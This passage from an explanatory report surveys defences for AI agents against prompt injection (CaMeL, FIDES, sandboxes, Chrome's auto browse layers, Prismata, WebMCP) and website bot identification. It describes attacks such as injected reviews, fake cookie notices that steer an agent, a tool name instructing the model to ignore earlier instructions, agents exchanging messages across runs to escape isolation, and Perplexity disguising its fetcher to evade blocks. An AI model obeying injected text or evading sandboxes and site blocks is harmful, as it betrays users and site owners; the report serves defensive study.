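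- TCR@*k* = (completed tasks with *v* ≤ *k*) ÷ (all tasks)

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It completes three, which need zero, one and three approvals, and fails the fourth. Its HITL load is four, its TCR@0 is 25% and its TCR@1 is 50%. Most benchmarks report the completion rate with unlimited approvals, which here is 75%.

The team's agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). FIDES gives each piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. Anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. If the user, the airline and the hotel may read an itinerary, but only the user and the airline may read a passport number, then only the user and the airline may read a document containing both. Under the two rules that cover most actions, the agent may take a consequential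 action only in a trusted context and may send data only to people permitted to read it.

CaMeL writes its whole program in advance, whereas FIDES chooses one action at a time and hides untrusted content from the planner. The planner can open this content, but its context then becomes untrusted, which restricts its later actions. PRUDENTIA improves on this by showing the planner the policies and labels, so it can avoid opening untrusted content unnecessarily. The planner can also prompt the user to endorse content as trustworthy. If an email contains a list of ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

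These are the AgentDojo results with OpenAI's o3-mini model. PRUDENTIA's load is calculated from the reported 2.9-fold reduction.

| Agent | HITL load | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent that asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic agent with labels and policy checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

Labels and policy checks alone removed about a third of the approvals without reducing the number of completed tasks. PRUDENTIA's advantage over FIDES was larger with a different model, o4-mini. Its approval load was 19.2, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

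The team also tested PRUDENTIA on WASP, a benchmark in which browser agents post comments and upvote posts on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Injections diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of tests, depending on the model and site. None diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent. One reason is that the injected text never reached its planner to confuse it. But these tasks suit the design unusually well, because an agent can upvote a post without reading it.

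The experiments counted approvals but involved no real users. The researchers assumed that a person would approve every legitimate action and stop every attack, which Anthropic's experiment with testers suggests is far too optimistic. The assumption makes all four agents look better than they are, probably the basic one most, because that agent relies on people most often. Endorsement is also risky, since a user who carelessly endorses a malicious email has in effect approved everything it asks for.

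Kolluri and colleagues also limit their claim to attacks. Policy checks can replace approvals meant to stop prompt injection, but they won't catch a model that misunderstands its task. An assistant that has read only the user's own request acts in a trusted context, so the checks could still let it buy the ticket for the wrong week.

### Sandboxes and what they can't see

CaMeL works with tools that have clear meanings, such as "pay" or "send email". A coding agent can also write and run programs, and an interpreter that checks a list of tools doesn't monitor what those programs do. A sandbox works at a lower level, restricting the files, programs and network connections available to the agent and anything the agent starts, usually with the help of the operating system.

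*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox designed on the assumption that the agent will eventually turn malicious. Developers write the policy in a formal language, and an automatic solver checks that the configuration doesn't contradict the policy. ClawLess then translates the policy into rules about system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file or sends data. A monitor outside the agent checks each call.

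Permissions can depend on what has already happened. For instance, a rule can let an agent use the internet only until it reads a sensitive file. A rule can also let an agent refer to a password or access key without reading it. This would suit the travel assistant's stored card. It would also have prevented the `ping` leak, because the model would never have read the keys it sent.

But a system call reveals little about what an action means. If the assistant sends a passport number to the airline, the operating system detects only an encrypted connection to some server. A rule against using the internet after reading the passport would prevent theft, but also the booking. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the same weakness in ordinary sandboxes, where an agent with permission to send email can leak data in a plausible message. It therefore recommends using CaMeL's checks alongside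 a sandbox.

Lu and colleagues report no experiments, so it isn't known how much ClawLess slows an agent down or how many legitimate tasks it blocks. The solver checks the policy but not the software that enforces it. Lu and colleagues assume that this software and the hardware have no vulnerabilities, though they acknowledge that no software or hardware is free of them.

### Turning a request into a policy

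All these systems enforce the policy they have, which may not be the one the user wants. "Don't share anything sensitive" is clear enough for a colleague, but software needs a list of what counts as sensitive and who may receive it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the goal as a formal policy that agrees with the user's words about every action in every situation. Nobody can check this completely, because the words are ambiguous. Existing systems often use a language model to translate the user's words into a policy and don't verify the result, so they may strictly enforce a mistaken policy.

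Asking users to write policies hasn't worked well either. The CaMeL paper lists the work of writing and maintaining policies as a limitation. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, says he struggles with the permission system for Amazon's cloud. In Yan's experiment, standing rules blocked less overreach than case-by-case decisions. These systems are more realistic for narrow jobs with policies written by professionals, such as paying a company's approved suppliers, than for a general assistant for the public.

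### When the plan depends on what the agent finds

Under CaMeL, an assistant can book flights for the dates given on a conference website, because the dates are only data. But if the website says the event has moved online, the assistant should not buy any flights. It can respond that way only if the planner foresaw the possibility and included it in the program.

Computer use makes this much harder, because an agent that clicks and types normally looks at the screen before each step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that writes a program with branches for the screens the agent might encounter. A quarantined model looks at the actual screen and answers questions such as whether a cookie notice is visible. These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for AgentDojo tasks. The design kept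 up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

It also allowed an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. An attacker can't add a step to the program but can influence which branch it takes. In one demonstration, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The program included a step to close cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. CaMeL's usual policies do little to prevent this, because the effect of "click at this position" depends on what is on the screen.

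A later system, COBRA, combines five candidate plans into one program. According to *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), COBRA completed 36 of 86 matched tasks when given up to five attempts at each, while the system of Foerster and colleagues completed 22.

Letting the planner read what it finds, as FIDES does, means it doesn't have to foresee everything, but it brings back the problem of labels. Nobody can yet tell which parts of a model's input influenced its output, so the output has to carry the restrictions of everything the model read. After a long task, that may include every email and web page the agent has opened, and the policy will then block almost every action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists possible remedies, such as measuring how much each input influenced the result, but treats them as future research.

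### Flaws in the enforcing software

A correct policy can still fail because of a bug in the software that applies it. CaMeL's interpreter uses a restricted form of Python, which is convenient because models write Python well. But *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that Python's flexible handling of data types and errors makes programs hard to analyse, and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

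Software that isolates programs has flaws too. Lu and colleagues counted 37 vulnerabilities, five of them critical, published over ten years for Docker, a common isolation tool. They found only one for gVisor, the more isolated alternative that ClawLess uses. Docker's wider use may explain part of the difference, since more people look for its flaws.

Agents now look for such flaws too. The package service that let OpenAI's agents reach the internet in July 2026 could also store data, and agents in supposedly separate runs used it to exchange messages. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* considers the objection that capable models will always escape confinement, and replies that this case shows incomplete enforcement, not that containment is impossible. That is a fair reading, but the objection still has force because an agent needs only one route out of the sandbox. A company therefore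 has to find every route, including those through ordinary services that nobody considers part of its security.

### What products enforce in late 2026

Widely used coding agents apply parts of this approach. Codex runs commands in a sandbox by default, and Claude Code combines its classifier with fixed permission rules and an optional sandbox. The sandboxes and fixed rules hold whatever the model outputs, as long as the software works and nobody switches them off. They restrict what the agent can reach, but unlike CaMeL, they don't track a piece of data from an email through the model to a payment.

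No widely used general assistant is publicly known to enforce a full design of that kind. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, whose affiliations include Google, cites CaMeL as an example of a model working with a policy-enforcing interpreter, but names no mainstream product that uses it. Kolluri and colleagues describe Codex, GitHub Copilot and Anthropic's computer-use agent as relying on human confirmation and lacking the information needed to determine when confirmation is unnecessary. A company could be using such a system without disclosing it. The most similar public systems are in browsers, where Chrome's Agent Origin Sets limit the websites an agent can read from or act on.

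## How does a browser confine an agent?

Long before agents existed, browsers had to run code from websites whose owners don't trust one another. The same-origin policy keeps scripts from different origins apart, even within a single page. For example, a shop may show an advertisement in an iframe, a frame that loads its content from another address. The advertisement's scripts can't read the shopping basket on the shop's page, and the shop's scripts can't read the contents of the frame.

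Site isolation puts different sites in separate processes. This protects other sites' data even if an attacker takes over one process through a bug in the code that displays pages. A site can include several origins. For example, `www.shop.example` and `accounts.shop.example` are different origins but belong to the same site.

Neither mechanism restricts an agent that reads one tab and types into another. Applying the same-origin policy to the agent itself would prevent much of its useful work. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, gives the example of an agent that collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another. But an unrestricted agent effectively bypasses site isolation. Google therefore designed a boundary that depends on the task.

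### One purchase, step by step

Google launched Chrome's agent, auto browse, on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). Suppose a user who is logged in to their webmail asks it to buy the best-reviewed rain jacket under €80 from a shop where they have an account. One review contains an instruction for agents to copy the newest email into the shop's public question box to unlock a discount.

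Chrome's design has five layers between that review and a harmful action. Each combines a model's judgement with fixed code:

| Layer | What a model judges | What fixed code does |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Origin Sets | Which origins the task needs | Keeps content from other origins away from the agent, and stops it clicking or typing there |
| Check on new destinations | Whether a new origin is relevant | Restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones |
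| User Alignment Critic | Whether an action serves the user's goal | Stops a vetoed action |
| Injection detector | Whether a page is trying to divert the agent | Stops actions based on flagged content |
| Confirmations | Whether a step is consequential, such as a payment | Requires approval for listed sensitive sites and for signing in with a saved password |

Agent Origin Sets are two lists that Chrome keeps for each session. The agent may read content from read-only origins, and may also click and type on read-writable ones. The shop would be read-writable, while a manufacturer's site with a size chart could be read-only. An unrelated company's advertisement would be on neither list, so Chrome wouldn't send that frame to the model. The hostile review still reaches the model, because the shop serves it from the same origin as the price and the buy button.

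The planner, the Gemini model that chooses each action, then reads the review. Google trains it on known attacks and uses spotlighting to steer it towards the user's instructions, but Parker still considers it "inherently vulnerable". Suppose it follows the review's instructions and proposes opening the webmail. Before navigating, Chrome has a variant of the critic check whether the new origin is relevant. The critic should refuse, since buying a jacket doesn't require a mailbox. The component that makes this decision never reads untrusted web content, so the review can't manipulate it directly. If the review had instead directed the agent to an address containing the email's text, the fixed rule on addresses should have blocked the visit.

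The origin sets would help less if the user had asked the agent to use a voucher from their email. They would then let the agent read the mailbox and write to the shop, which is the flow the attacker wants. The next obstacle is the User Alignment Critic, a second model built with Gemini that reviews each proposed action using only metadata about that action. If the metadata shows that the planner is about to post an email in a public question box, the critic can veto the action as irrelevant to buying a jacket. The planner then receives feedback and tries another approach, and it can return control to the user after repeated failures.

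How well the critic works depends on what metadata it receives, which Parker doesn't list. "Type text into field 14" would give the critic very little information, while a full copy of the field's label and text might include the attacker's words. The planner also proposes the action, so if it has been misled, its description of the action may be misleading too.

The injection detector checks every page while the planner is working. If it flags the review as an attack, Chrome stops the actions that follow from it. Parker acknowledges that the detector can't flag every attack, and a review that reads like an ordinary shop notice would be hard to detect.

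The agent should pause at the checkout so that the user can approve the payment or complete it themselves. Parker writes that the agent "will try to" pause before such steps, because it has to recognise them first. The rules for saved passwords and for listed sites, such as banks and medical portals, are firmer, but neither applies to a shop where the user has already logged in. Even an attentive user couldn't tell from the payment page that the agent had posted an email ten steps earlier.

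In most rows of the table, the fixed code only carries out a model's decision. This makes the design weaker than a bank's €400 limit, which doesn't depend on anyone understanding the task. The planner and the critic are both Gemini models, so they may miss the same problems.

### What Google has released and measured

The first version was simpler than the design. Parker wrote in December 2025 that this version tracked only the read-writable set, because Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks before adding more. Without a separate list of readable origins, Chrome may have had no basis for hiding the advertisement in the jacket example.

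Google doesn't say in its later statements whether the second list has shipped. Bawa (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* that in April the security team was tuning the layers based on real use and had built more sets of attacks to test them. In August, Berschadski (2026) wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome limits the agent to origins relevant to the task, but he didn't distinguish reading from writing. He also described extending existing controls for companies to agents, so that an agent can't open or export data that the employee couldn't. Chrome's history also marks the background pages that an agent visited.

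The source code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Chrome, sets the default for each feature. In a copy from June 2026, the prompt for sensitive sites is on by default, and websites are blocked from opening the computer's file picker while the agent works. The check on navigation to new origins is off by default, as is the screenshot method that can hide frames from other sites. Comments in the code describe a "dark launch" mode for the navigation check, in which Chrome asks a server to validate a new destination and only logs the answer. Google can override these defaults remotely for some or all users, so they don't show which features a particular user has, but they suggest that Google was still introducing parts of the design gradually.

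None of these accounts gives an attack success rate for Chrome, with or without the layers, or the rate at which the critic vetoes something the user wanted. Google does measure attack success internally. Parker describes automated attacks on the agent, with priority given to those delivered through social media posts and advertisements, whose success rate helps engineers judge each change. Google also pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of the agent's security boundaries.

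Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes thousands of simulated websites on which engineers can test auto browse without harming real ones. The agent visits what appears to be a site's real address, but a proxy intercepts the connection and serves a synthetic copy. Google avoided obviously fake addresses because signs of a test may change a model's behaviour. Each run starts from the same clean state, so engineers can repeat an attack after changing a defence and attribute any difference in the result to that change.

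The main outside evidence comes from Zenity, whose researchers got Gemini in Chrome to delete live cloud servers. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* (2026) reports that they also struggled to get it to open a malicious address, and succeeded only by splitting the address into pieces for Gemini to reassemble. Google was the only one of the five companies to patch every flaw Zenity reported. These findings suggest that Google's security team is responsive and that its limits on which addresses Gemini can open are somewhat stronger, but one team's attacks aren't enough to estimate a failure rate.

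By October, Google had extended auto browse to paying subscribers in India on desktop and Android, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*

### Moving the agent off the user's computer

A browser maker can also limit what the agent can reach on the machine itself, as OpenAI did by giving Atlas no access to local files.

Google goes further with a separate Gemini agent that runs in the cloud. Its *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* explains that, by default, this agent browses and runs code in a small virtual machine that hardware isolates from other virtual machines. An attacker who took over the agent's browser would be in a machine that doesn't hold the user's files or programs.

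The isolation protects the user's computer more than their accounts. In Google's example, a user asks the agent to explain an electricity bill, and it searches their email and the utility company's website. The agent needs the same private data as one running on the user's own computer, and an attacker could still try to extract that data through a hostile email. Google uses fixed rules outside the model to restrict which addresses the agent can open or send information to. It also scans emails and pages for injections before the planner reads them, whereas Chrome's detector runs at the same time as the planner. Scanning first keeps recognised attacks out of the planner's context, but the agent has to wait for the scan to finish.

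### Separating a review from the buy button

Origin Sets treat everything the shop serves as equally trustworthy. Prismata, a research system from the University of California, Berkeley, divides the page into smaller parts. The Prismata paper (Villa and Tan, 2026) explains why this is difficult. A tool called "send email" has a clear meaning, but a browser agent's action may be just "click element 101". Whether that click buys a jacket or posts a reply depends on the page, and an attacker may have written part of the page.

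Browsers represent a page as a tree of nested elements, and Prismata uses this structure. A buy button might be inside a product panel, which is inside the page's main section. For each button, link or form field, Prismata gives a model only the user's task and the chain of elements leading to that control. On the jacket page, the model would use the "Change delivery address" link's own text and the account menu around it to assess whether the task needs the link. The hostile review is on a different branch, so it can't influence the result. Because the link isn't needed to buy a jacket, Prismata would disable it.

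The "Reply" button under the review is harder, because its chain may pass through the attacker's text. Here Prismata borrows from the Biba model of 1977, which aimed to stop less trusted data from corrupting more trusted data. A labelling model works down from the top of the tree and sees one level at a time. When it reaches a heading such as "Customer reviews", it labels everything below as user content without reading it. A label can be less trusted than the one above it, but never more trusted. The user asked for the best-reviewed jacket, so for this task the agent could read the reviews but couldn't click anything among them.

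A third model, which receives only the task and no page content, decides which kinds of content the task needs. Fixed code then applies the labels by removing unneeded content and rejecting actions on disabled elements. As in Chrome, ordinary software enforces the models' decisions.

The method depends on two assumptions about how people build websites, and Villa and Tan tested both on 5,664 pages. Of 90,408 pieces of untrusted content, only 1.2% had a clickable or fillable element beneath them in the tree. In all but 94 of those cases, a heading or similar cue came first. Most of the 94 were ordinary links. Excluding them, on the assumption that following a link on a well-built site changes nothing, leaves 15 cases (0.017% of the total). Language models identified the untrusted content and the cues, so their mistakes could have affected these percentages.

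The researchers tested the defence on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and similar services. They ran each experiment three times with GPT-5.4-mini as the agent.

| Measure | Without Prismata | With Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no attack | 29.9% | 26.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack, average | 4.5% | 23.0% |
| Successful attacks: pop-up offering a shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% |
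| Successful attacks: pop-up announcing that the task is complete | 92.5% | 0% |
| Successful attacks: pop-up telling the agent to ignore its instructions | 100% | 0% |
| Successful attacks, average | 85.5% | 0.7% |

All three attacks were pop-ups in the style of advertisements. This favours Prismata, which can remove advertisements completely because few tasks need them. An agent whose task requires reading reviews still sees a hostile review. An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the planted content, for example by clicking it, so the percentages don't measure stolen data or money.

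In another test, closer to the jacket example, the attack tried to change the user's email address through the site's own settings. It succeeded once in 21 attempts without Prismata and never with it, a difference too small to show anything. Adaptive versions of the pop-up attacks, run on a set of 20 tasks, succeeded 65% to 100% of the time without Prismata and never with it. Zero successes in 20 attempts would still be consistent with a true success rate as high as about 14%.

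Villa and Tan describe the fall from 29.9% to 26.6% as preserving most of the agent's usefulness. The agent completed about one-ninth fewer tasks with Prismata than without it. The larger problem is that the agent failed seven tasks in ten even with no defence and no attacker. The full GPT-5.4 model completed only 33.6%. Not many people would let an agent this unreliable make a purchase unsupervised. The low starting point also makes it uncertain how much Prismata would hinder better agents. The tasks that GPT-5.4-mini can finish are probably the easier ones, and a stronger agent attempting longer tasks would need more of the page and might meet more wrongly disabled buttons.

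To see how often such mistakes occur, an expert labelled 20 pages by hand, taking about an hour on each. Of the six models tested, GPT-5.4-nano made the fewest dangerous errors. The expert also allowed 98.7% of the elements it left available, but the model left available only 82.7% of the elements the expert allowed. The paper warns that one wrong label on an important element could be enough for an attack.

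When Prismata could reuse labels from similar pages, its requests to additional models raised the cost of 20 tasks from about $1.11 to $1.62. These requests took roughly 2,350 seconds in total, more than the agent's own requests, although Prismata runs many of them in parallel.

Prismata reads only text, so it doesn't stop instructions hidden in an image. It also can't prevent a fake review from persuading the agent to choose a bad jacket. Villa and Tan exclude this kind of attack because the agent can make the bad choice without any extra permission.

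### Tools that websites offer to agents

The Web Model Context Protocol, or WebMCP, lets a website offer named tools to agents in the browser, which could spare them much of the guesswork in using a page. A shop might provide an `add_to_basket` tool that takes a product and a quantity, and the agent could call it instead of looking for the right button. Sites can try WebMCP in a public trial that began with Chrome 149, according to Google (2026).

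A call to a named tool gives a critic more information than "click element 101", but named tools also give attackers two places to put instructions. Google (2026), in its guidance for agent developers, calls the first a malicious manifest, in which a website hides instructions in a tool's name, description or parameters. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a Microsoft presentation (Huang, 2025), gives the example of a weather tool whose name includes an instruction to ignore earlier instructions and provide the user's location. The agent can read this text before it has called any tool.

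The second is a contaminated output, where an honest site's tool returns text written by someone else. If the shop offers a `get_reviews` tool, the hostile jacket review arrives through the tool instead of the page, and the planner is just as exposed to it.

Google advises agent builders to limit the agent to relevant origins, reject outputs above a set length, and assume that a tool changes something unless its description or labels clearly state otherwise. Fixed code can enforce these limits. Google also recommends models that scan tool descriptions and outputs for injections, and a critic that compares each tool call with the user's request. The critic should allow personal information in a call only if the tool can't work without it, which would stop the weather tool from collecting more than a location.

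For high-risk content, the guidance suggests converting untrusted text to Base64, which encodes it as letters and digits. This prevents an attacker from imitating the marker that ends the untrusted section, but makes the text about a third longer. The model still has to decode the text and read any instructions in it, so the protection depends on the model not following them. Google also lists telling the model to respect a site's warning labels among its "deterministic" guardrails, but that term is too strong because a model may not obey.

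Websites supply those labels. In guidance updated in September, Google (2026) asks them to mark tools that return content from users or outside sources, tools with serious or irreversible effects, and tools that change nothing. An agent or browser can then ask the user before calling a tool that books travel or transfers money. Other websites can't use a site's tools by default, but the site can share a tool with origins it names. Google warns that sharing even a read-only tool, such as one that lists a user's favourite products, reveals something about the user.

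An honest shop can label its reviews as untrusted, which gives the agent information that Prismata has to infer. A dishonest shop can omit the label, or present an order-placing tool as one that checks sizes. The agent's critic might then approve the call because the tool's name looks harmless.

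## How can a website tell people, crawlers and agents apart?

Chrome's limits protect the person who uses an agent, but the websites the agent visits need protection too. An airline may want to slow down crawlers and block software that tests stolen passwords, but still sell tickets to customers who send agents. To do that, it has to tell these visitors apart.

Suppose four automated visitors request the same page from the airline in the Lisbon example. Each request comes from an IP address, which shows the sender's network, and includes a user-agent string, a line of text naming the program. A browser that has visited before usually sends cookies as well.

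| Visitor | Purpose | What the airline can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Training crawler, such as GPTBot | Collects text for training a model | A declared name, and requests for many pages |
| Search crawler, such as Googlebot | Builds a search index | A declared name, requests for many pages, and later some people who arrive from search results |
| Fetcher, such as ChatGPT-User | Answers one user's question | A declared name and a request for a few pages, but not who asked |
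| Browser agent in the user's own session | Carries out a task, such as a booking | The customer's own cookies, usually their IP address and an ordinary browser's name, and the pattern of clicks and typing |

Any program can copy another's user-agent string. IP addresses are harder to fake, but bot operators get them from cloud companies, which share them between customers and reassign them (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*). A list of trusted addresses therefore soon goes out of date.

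Browser agents often don't identify themselves by name. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) notes that an agent built on Chromium may present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly. A booking made by the agent can therefore look to an airline just like one made by the customer.

### Asking crawlers to stay away

A site can state its rules for crawlers in a file named robots.txt. Martijn Koster, a Dutch software engineer, proposed the format in 1994. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9309 in 2022. The airline's file might contain:

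```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /account/
```

The site owner uses the first two lines to ask OpenAI's GPTBot to stay away from the whole site, and the last two to ask all other crawlers to avoid the account pages.

Nothing enforces these requests. The IETF's *Robots Exclusion Protocol* says crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which are "not a form of access authorization", so the airline still needs a login to protect its account pages. Breaking the rules may still have legal consequences, according to research summarised in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), a study of robots.txt on reputable and misinformation websites.

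The robots.txt standard's example of a crawler is a search engine that follows links from page to page. A fetcher that opens one page to answer someone's question doesn't fit this description well. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a study of such fetchers, says robots.txt arguably applies to them because they pass the page to software, whereas a browser shows it to the user. Companies disagree about whether it applies. The same argument might cover a browser agent because a model reads the page, but the user may be looking at it too.

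A site also has to write its robots.txt rules by name rather than by purpose, so it can allow search and refuse training only if the crawler's operator offers a separate name for each use. Google offers Google-Extended, which a site can disallow to refuse training of future Gemini models without affecting its place in Google Search. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a replacement for robots.txt, adds that a site can't use the file to check whether a visitor calling itself GPTBot really is.

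### Do crawlers comply?

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) studied 36 websites run by their university, Duke. They recorded about 3.9 million requests between 12 February and 29 March 2025 and identified 130 bots that declared their names. On one busy site, they posted three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt for two weeks each.

Compliance fell as the rules became stricter, perhaps partly because a bot can appear to follow a lenient rule without reading it if its normal behaviour already satisfies the rule. Bots that collect data for search-engine marketing complied most, search engine crawlers were among the worst, and AI assistants and AI data scrapers were in between. AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

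The results for these categories may reflect a few busy bots more than each industry as a whole. YisouSpider, a search engine crawler, and Applebot, which the researchers class as an AI search crawler, together made about three-quarters of the visits by known bots. Some apparent violations also came from impostors using another bot's name.

An earlier test that Kim and colleagues cite was more encouraging but much smaller. Six of the seven AI bots that visited the test site respected robots.txt, as their operators had promised. The exception was Bytespider, whose operator, ByteDance, had made no such promise.

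Fetchers seem less likely to comply with robots.txt. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* reports that OpenAI's and xAI's fetchers didn't honour it, so opting out there doesn't stop them. The evidence therefore supports using robots.txt to turn away crawlers whose operators have promised to obey it, but not relying on it where ignoring it would cause harm.

### Cloudflare and Perplexity

The status of fetchers became a public dispute on 4 August 2025, when Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers. Its customers had complained that Perplexity could still reach their pages after they disallowed its bots in robots.txt and blocked them with firewall rules, which refuse requests outright.

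*Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (Corral, Singhal and colleagues) describes a test by Cloudflare. The engineers bought new domains, which no search engine had indexed, and published no links to them. They disallowed all bots in robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's two declared bots, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User, at the firewall. When they asked Perplexity about the domains, it still described their content in detail.

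According to Cloudflare, Perplexity responded to a block by sending requests that identified themselves as coming from Chrome on a Mac, from addresses outside its published range. Cloudflare estimated that Perplexity made 3 to 6 million of these disguised requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million under its own name. In the same Cloudflare test, ChatGPT's fetcher read robots.txt and stopped. It also stopped when Cloudflare replaced the robots.txt rule with a block page. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

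Perplexity replied that fetching a page because a user asked about it isn't crawling. On this view, its software does the job of the user's browser, so rules for crawlers don't apply.

Cloudflare's test can't refute that argument. An engineer had asked about each domain before Perplexity described it, so the test doesn't show that Perplexity was collecting pages nobody had asked about. But the argument doesn't justify disguising the fetcher, because a site owner who blocks Perplexity-User in a firewall has refused that fetcher by name, whether or not its work counts as crawling.

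The test is good evidence that Perplexity got past the blocks, since its answers contained details of unpublicised pages that had no other obvious source. The daily totals are harder to check because Cloudflare attributed the disguised requests to Perplexity using machine learning and network signals that it didn't publish in detail. Cloudflare also sells bot protection and, a month earlier, had begun testing a service that charges crawlers for access.

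The later finding that OpenAI's fetchers don't honour robots.txt conflicts with Cloudflare's result for ChatGPT. Either OpenAI changed its practice or the two tests differed. A site can still block a fetcher that ignores robots.txt if the fetcher uses its own name rather than hiding its identity.

### Recognising visitors that don't declare themselves

A site can look for other clues when a visitor doesn't reliably identify itself. It can check the browser fingerprint, which combines technical details such as the software version, screen size and installed fonts. It can also record how the visitor scrolls, clicks and types.

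Researchers have begun to adapt fingerprinting to AI agents, in work such as *FP-Agent* (2026) and *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026). Behaviour may be a more useful clue than browser characteristics, because an agent can use the same browser as a person but operate it differently. In the Perplexity dispute, Cloudflare reported that it had classified all the disguised traffic it observed as automated, but it could not count any traffic it had failed to notice.

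Behavioural detection also has drawbacks. The site has to monitor how every human visitor types and clicks, and an agent's developer can probably make the agent imitate a person more closely. Mistakes also affect honest agents. Akamai, which sells bot detection, concedes in *Bot Management for the Agentic Era* that some legitimate agents may be grouped with malicious bots unless they can prove their identity.

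### Signing each request

Web Bot Auth lets honest operators provide that proof. Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, describe it in a draft standard. It works as follows:

1. The operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website.
2. Before sending a request, the agent uses the private key to sign parts of it, following the method in RFC 9421. These parts must include the name of the site it is visiting or the full address of the page, and the signature must have a creation time and an expiry time.
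3. The site reads where the operator publishes its key, fetches the key and checks the signature. It can keep a copy of the key for later requests.
4. The site applies its own policy, such as allowing the request, limiting how many more it will accept, or blocking it.

A request to the airline might look like this, with the signature shortened:

```
GET /fares/lisbon HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
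Signature-Agent: sig="https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1767225600;expires=1767225660;
    keyid="ba3e64==";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:abc...:
```

Here `@authority` stands for the airline's domain name, and the signature expires after 60 seconds. An impostor can copy the assistant's web address into its own request but can't produce a new valid signature without the private key.

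A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at `assistant.example` signed those parts of the request. It doesn't by itself prove who operates the agent. If the airline already knows which company controls that address, it can reasonably attribute the request to that company. But a criminal can register a new domain, publish a key there and sign every request correctly.

A signature also doesn't prove good behaviour. The *Detectable Bots Directory* kept by Fingerprint, a company that identifies website visitors, lists a commercial scraping tool as "signed", along with several agents. Fingerprint claims to detect authorised agents with "100% certainty", according to Help Net Security's *Fingerprint enables enterprises to tell trusted AI agents apart from bots* (2026). Even if that is true of agents that take part in its scheme, it doesn't show how well Fingerprint detects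 those that don't.

The draft does not cover whether the user consented to a request. If a hostile web page tricks an agent into making a purchase, the agent's signature on that request is still valid.

The signature in the example covers the airline's name but not the page or the content of the request, so anyone who obtained a copy could attach it to a different request to the airline until it expired. The draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, while Rijo reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute. An operator can also sign the page's address and the request's content. If someone steals the private key, the operator can remove the matching public key from its website, but other sites may keep accepting the stolen key until they refresh their copies of the public key.

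Most web requests have no signature. Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature isn't evidence that the visitor is automated, human or trying to hide.

### Who uses Web Bot Auth?

Companies began using Web Bot Auth before the IETF had agreed on it. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025 and was accepting signatures in its verified bots programme by July. The IETF approved a working group in October 2025, and the group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026. The draft is not a finished standard and will expire on 5 March 2027 unless its editors update it.

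OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, and so does the browser Amazon offers to agent developers. Google signs only some of its agent's requests and calls this use experimental. It advises sites to keep relying mainly on IP addresses and related network checks. Cloudflare checks signatures for the sites on its network, and Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* describes a similar service that lets each customer decide how to treat a verified bot. Visa and Mastercard have built agent payment schemes on the same method.

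A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let an operator publish its agent's purpose and expected request rate. A site could compare the declared rate with the traffic it receives, but it would mostly have to take the purpose on trust.

### Saying how AI companies may use a page

An airline that has verified a crawler may still want to let it index a page but not use the page to train a model. Another IETF working group is developing a common vocabulary for such preferences, but doesn't plan any technical enforcement. The group failed to agree on an earlier version and cut the contentious terms. Its August 2026 draft, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), still has a notice that the contents don't reflect consensus.

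On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would honour a shared signal for training, which Kevin Kelley of Anthropic had proposed the same day. Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* explains how it works. To opt out everything except its timetable, the airline would add these lines to robots.txt:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
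Disallow: /
Allow: /timetable/
```

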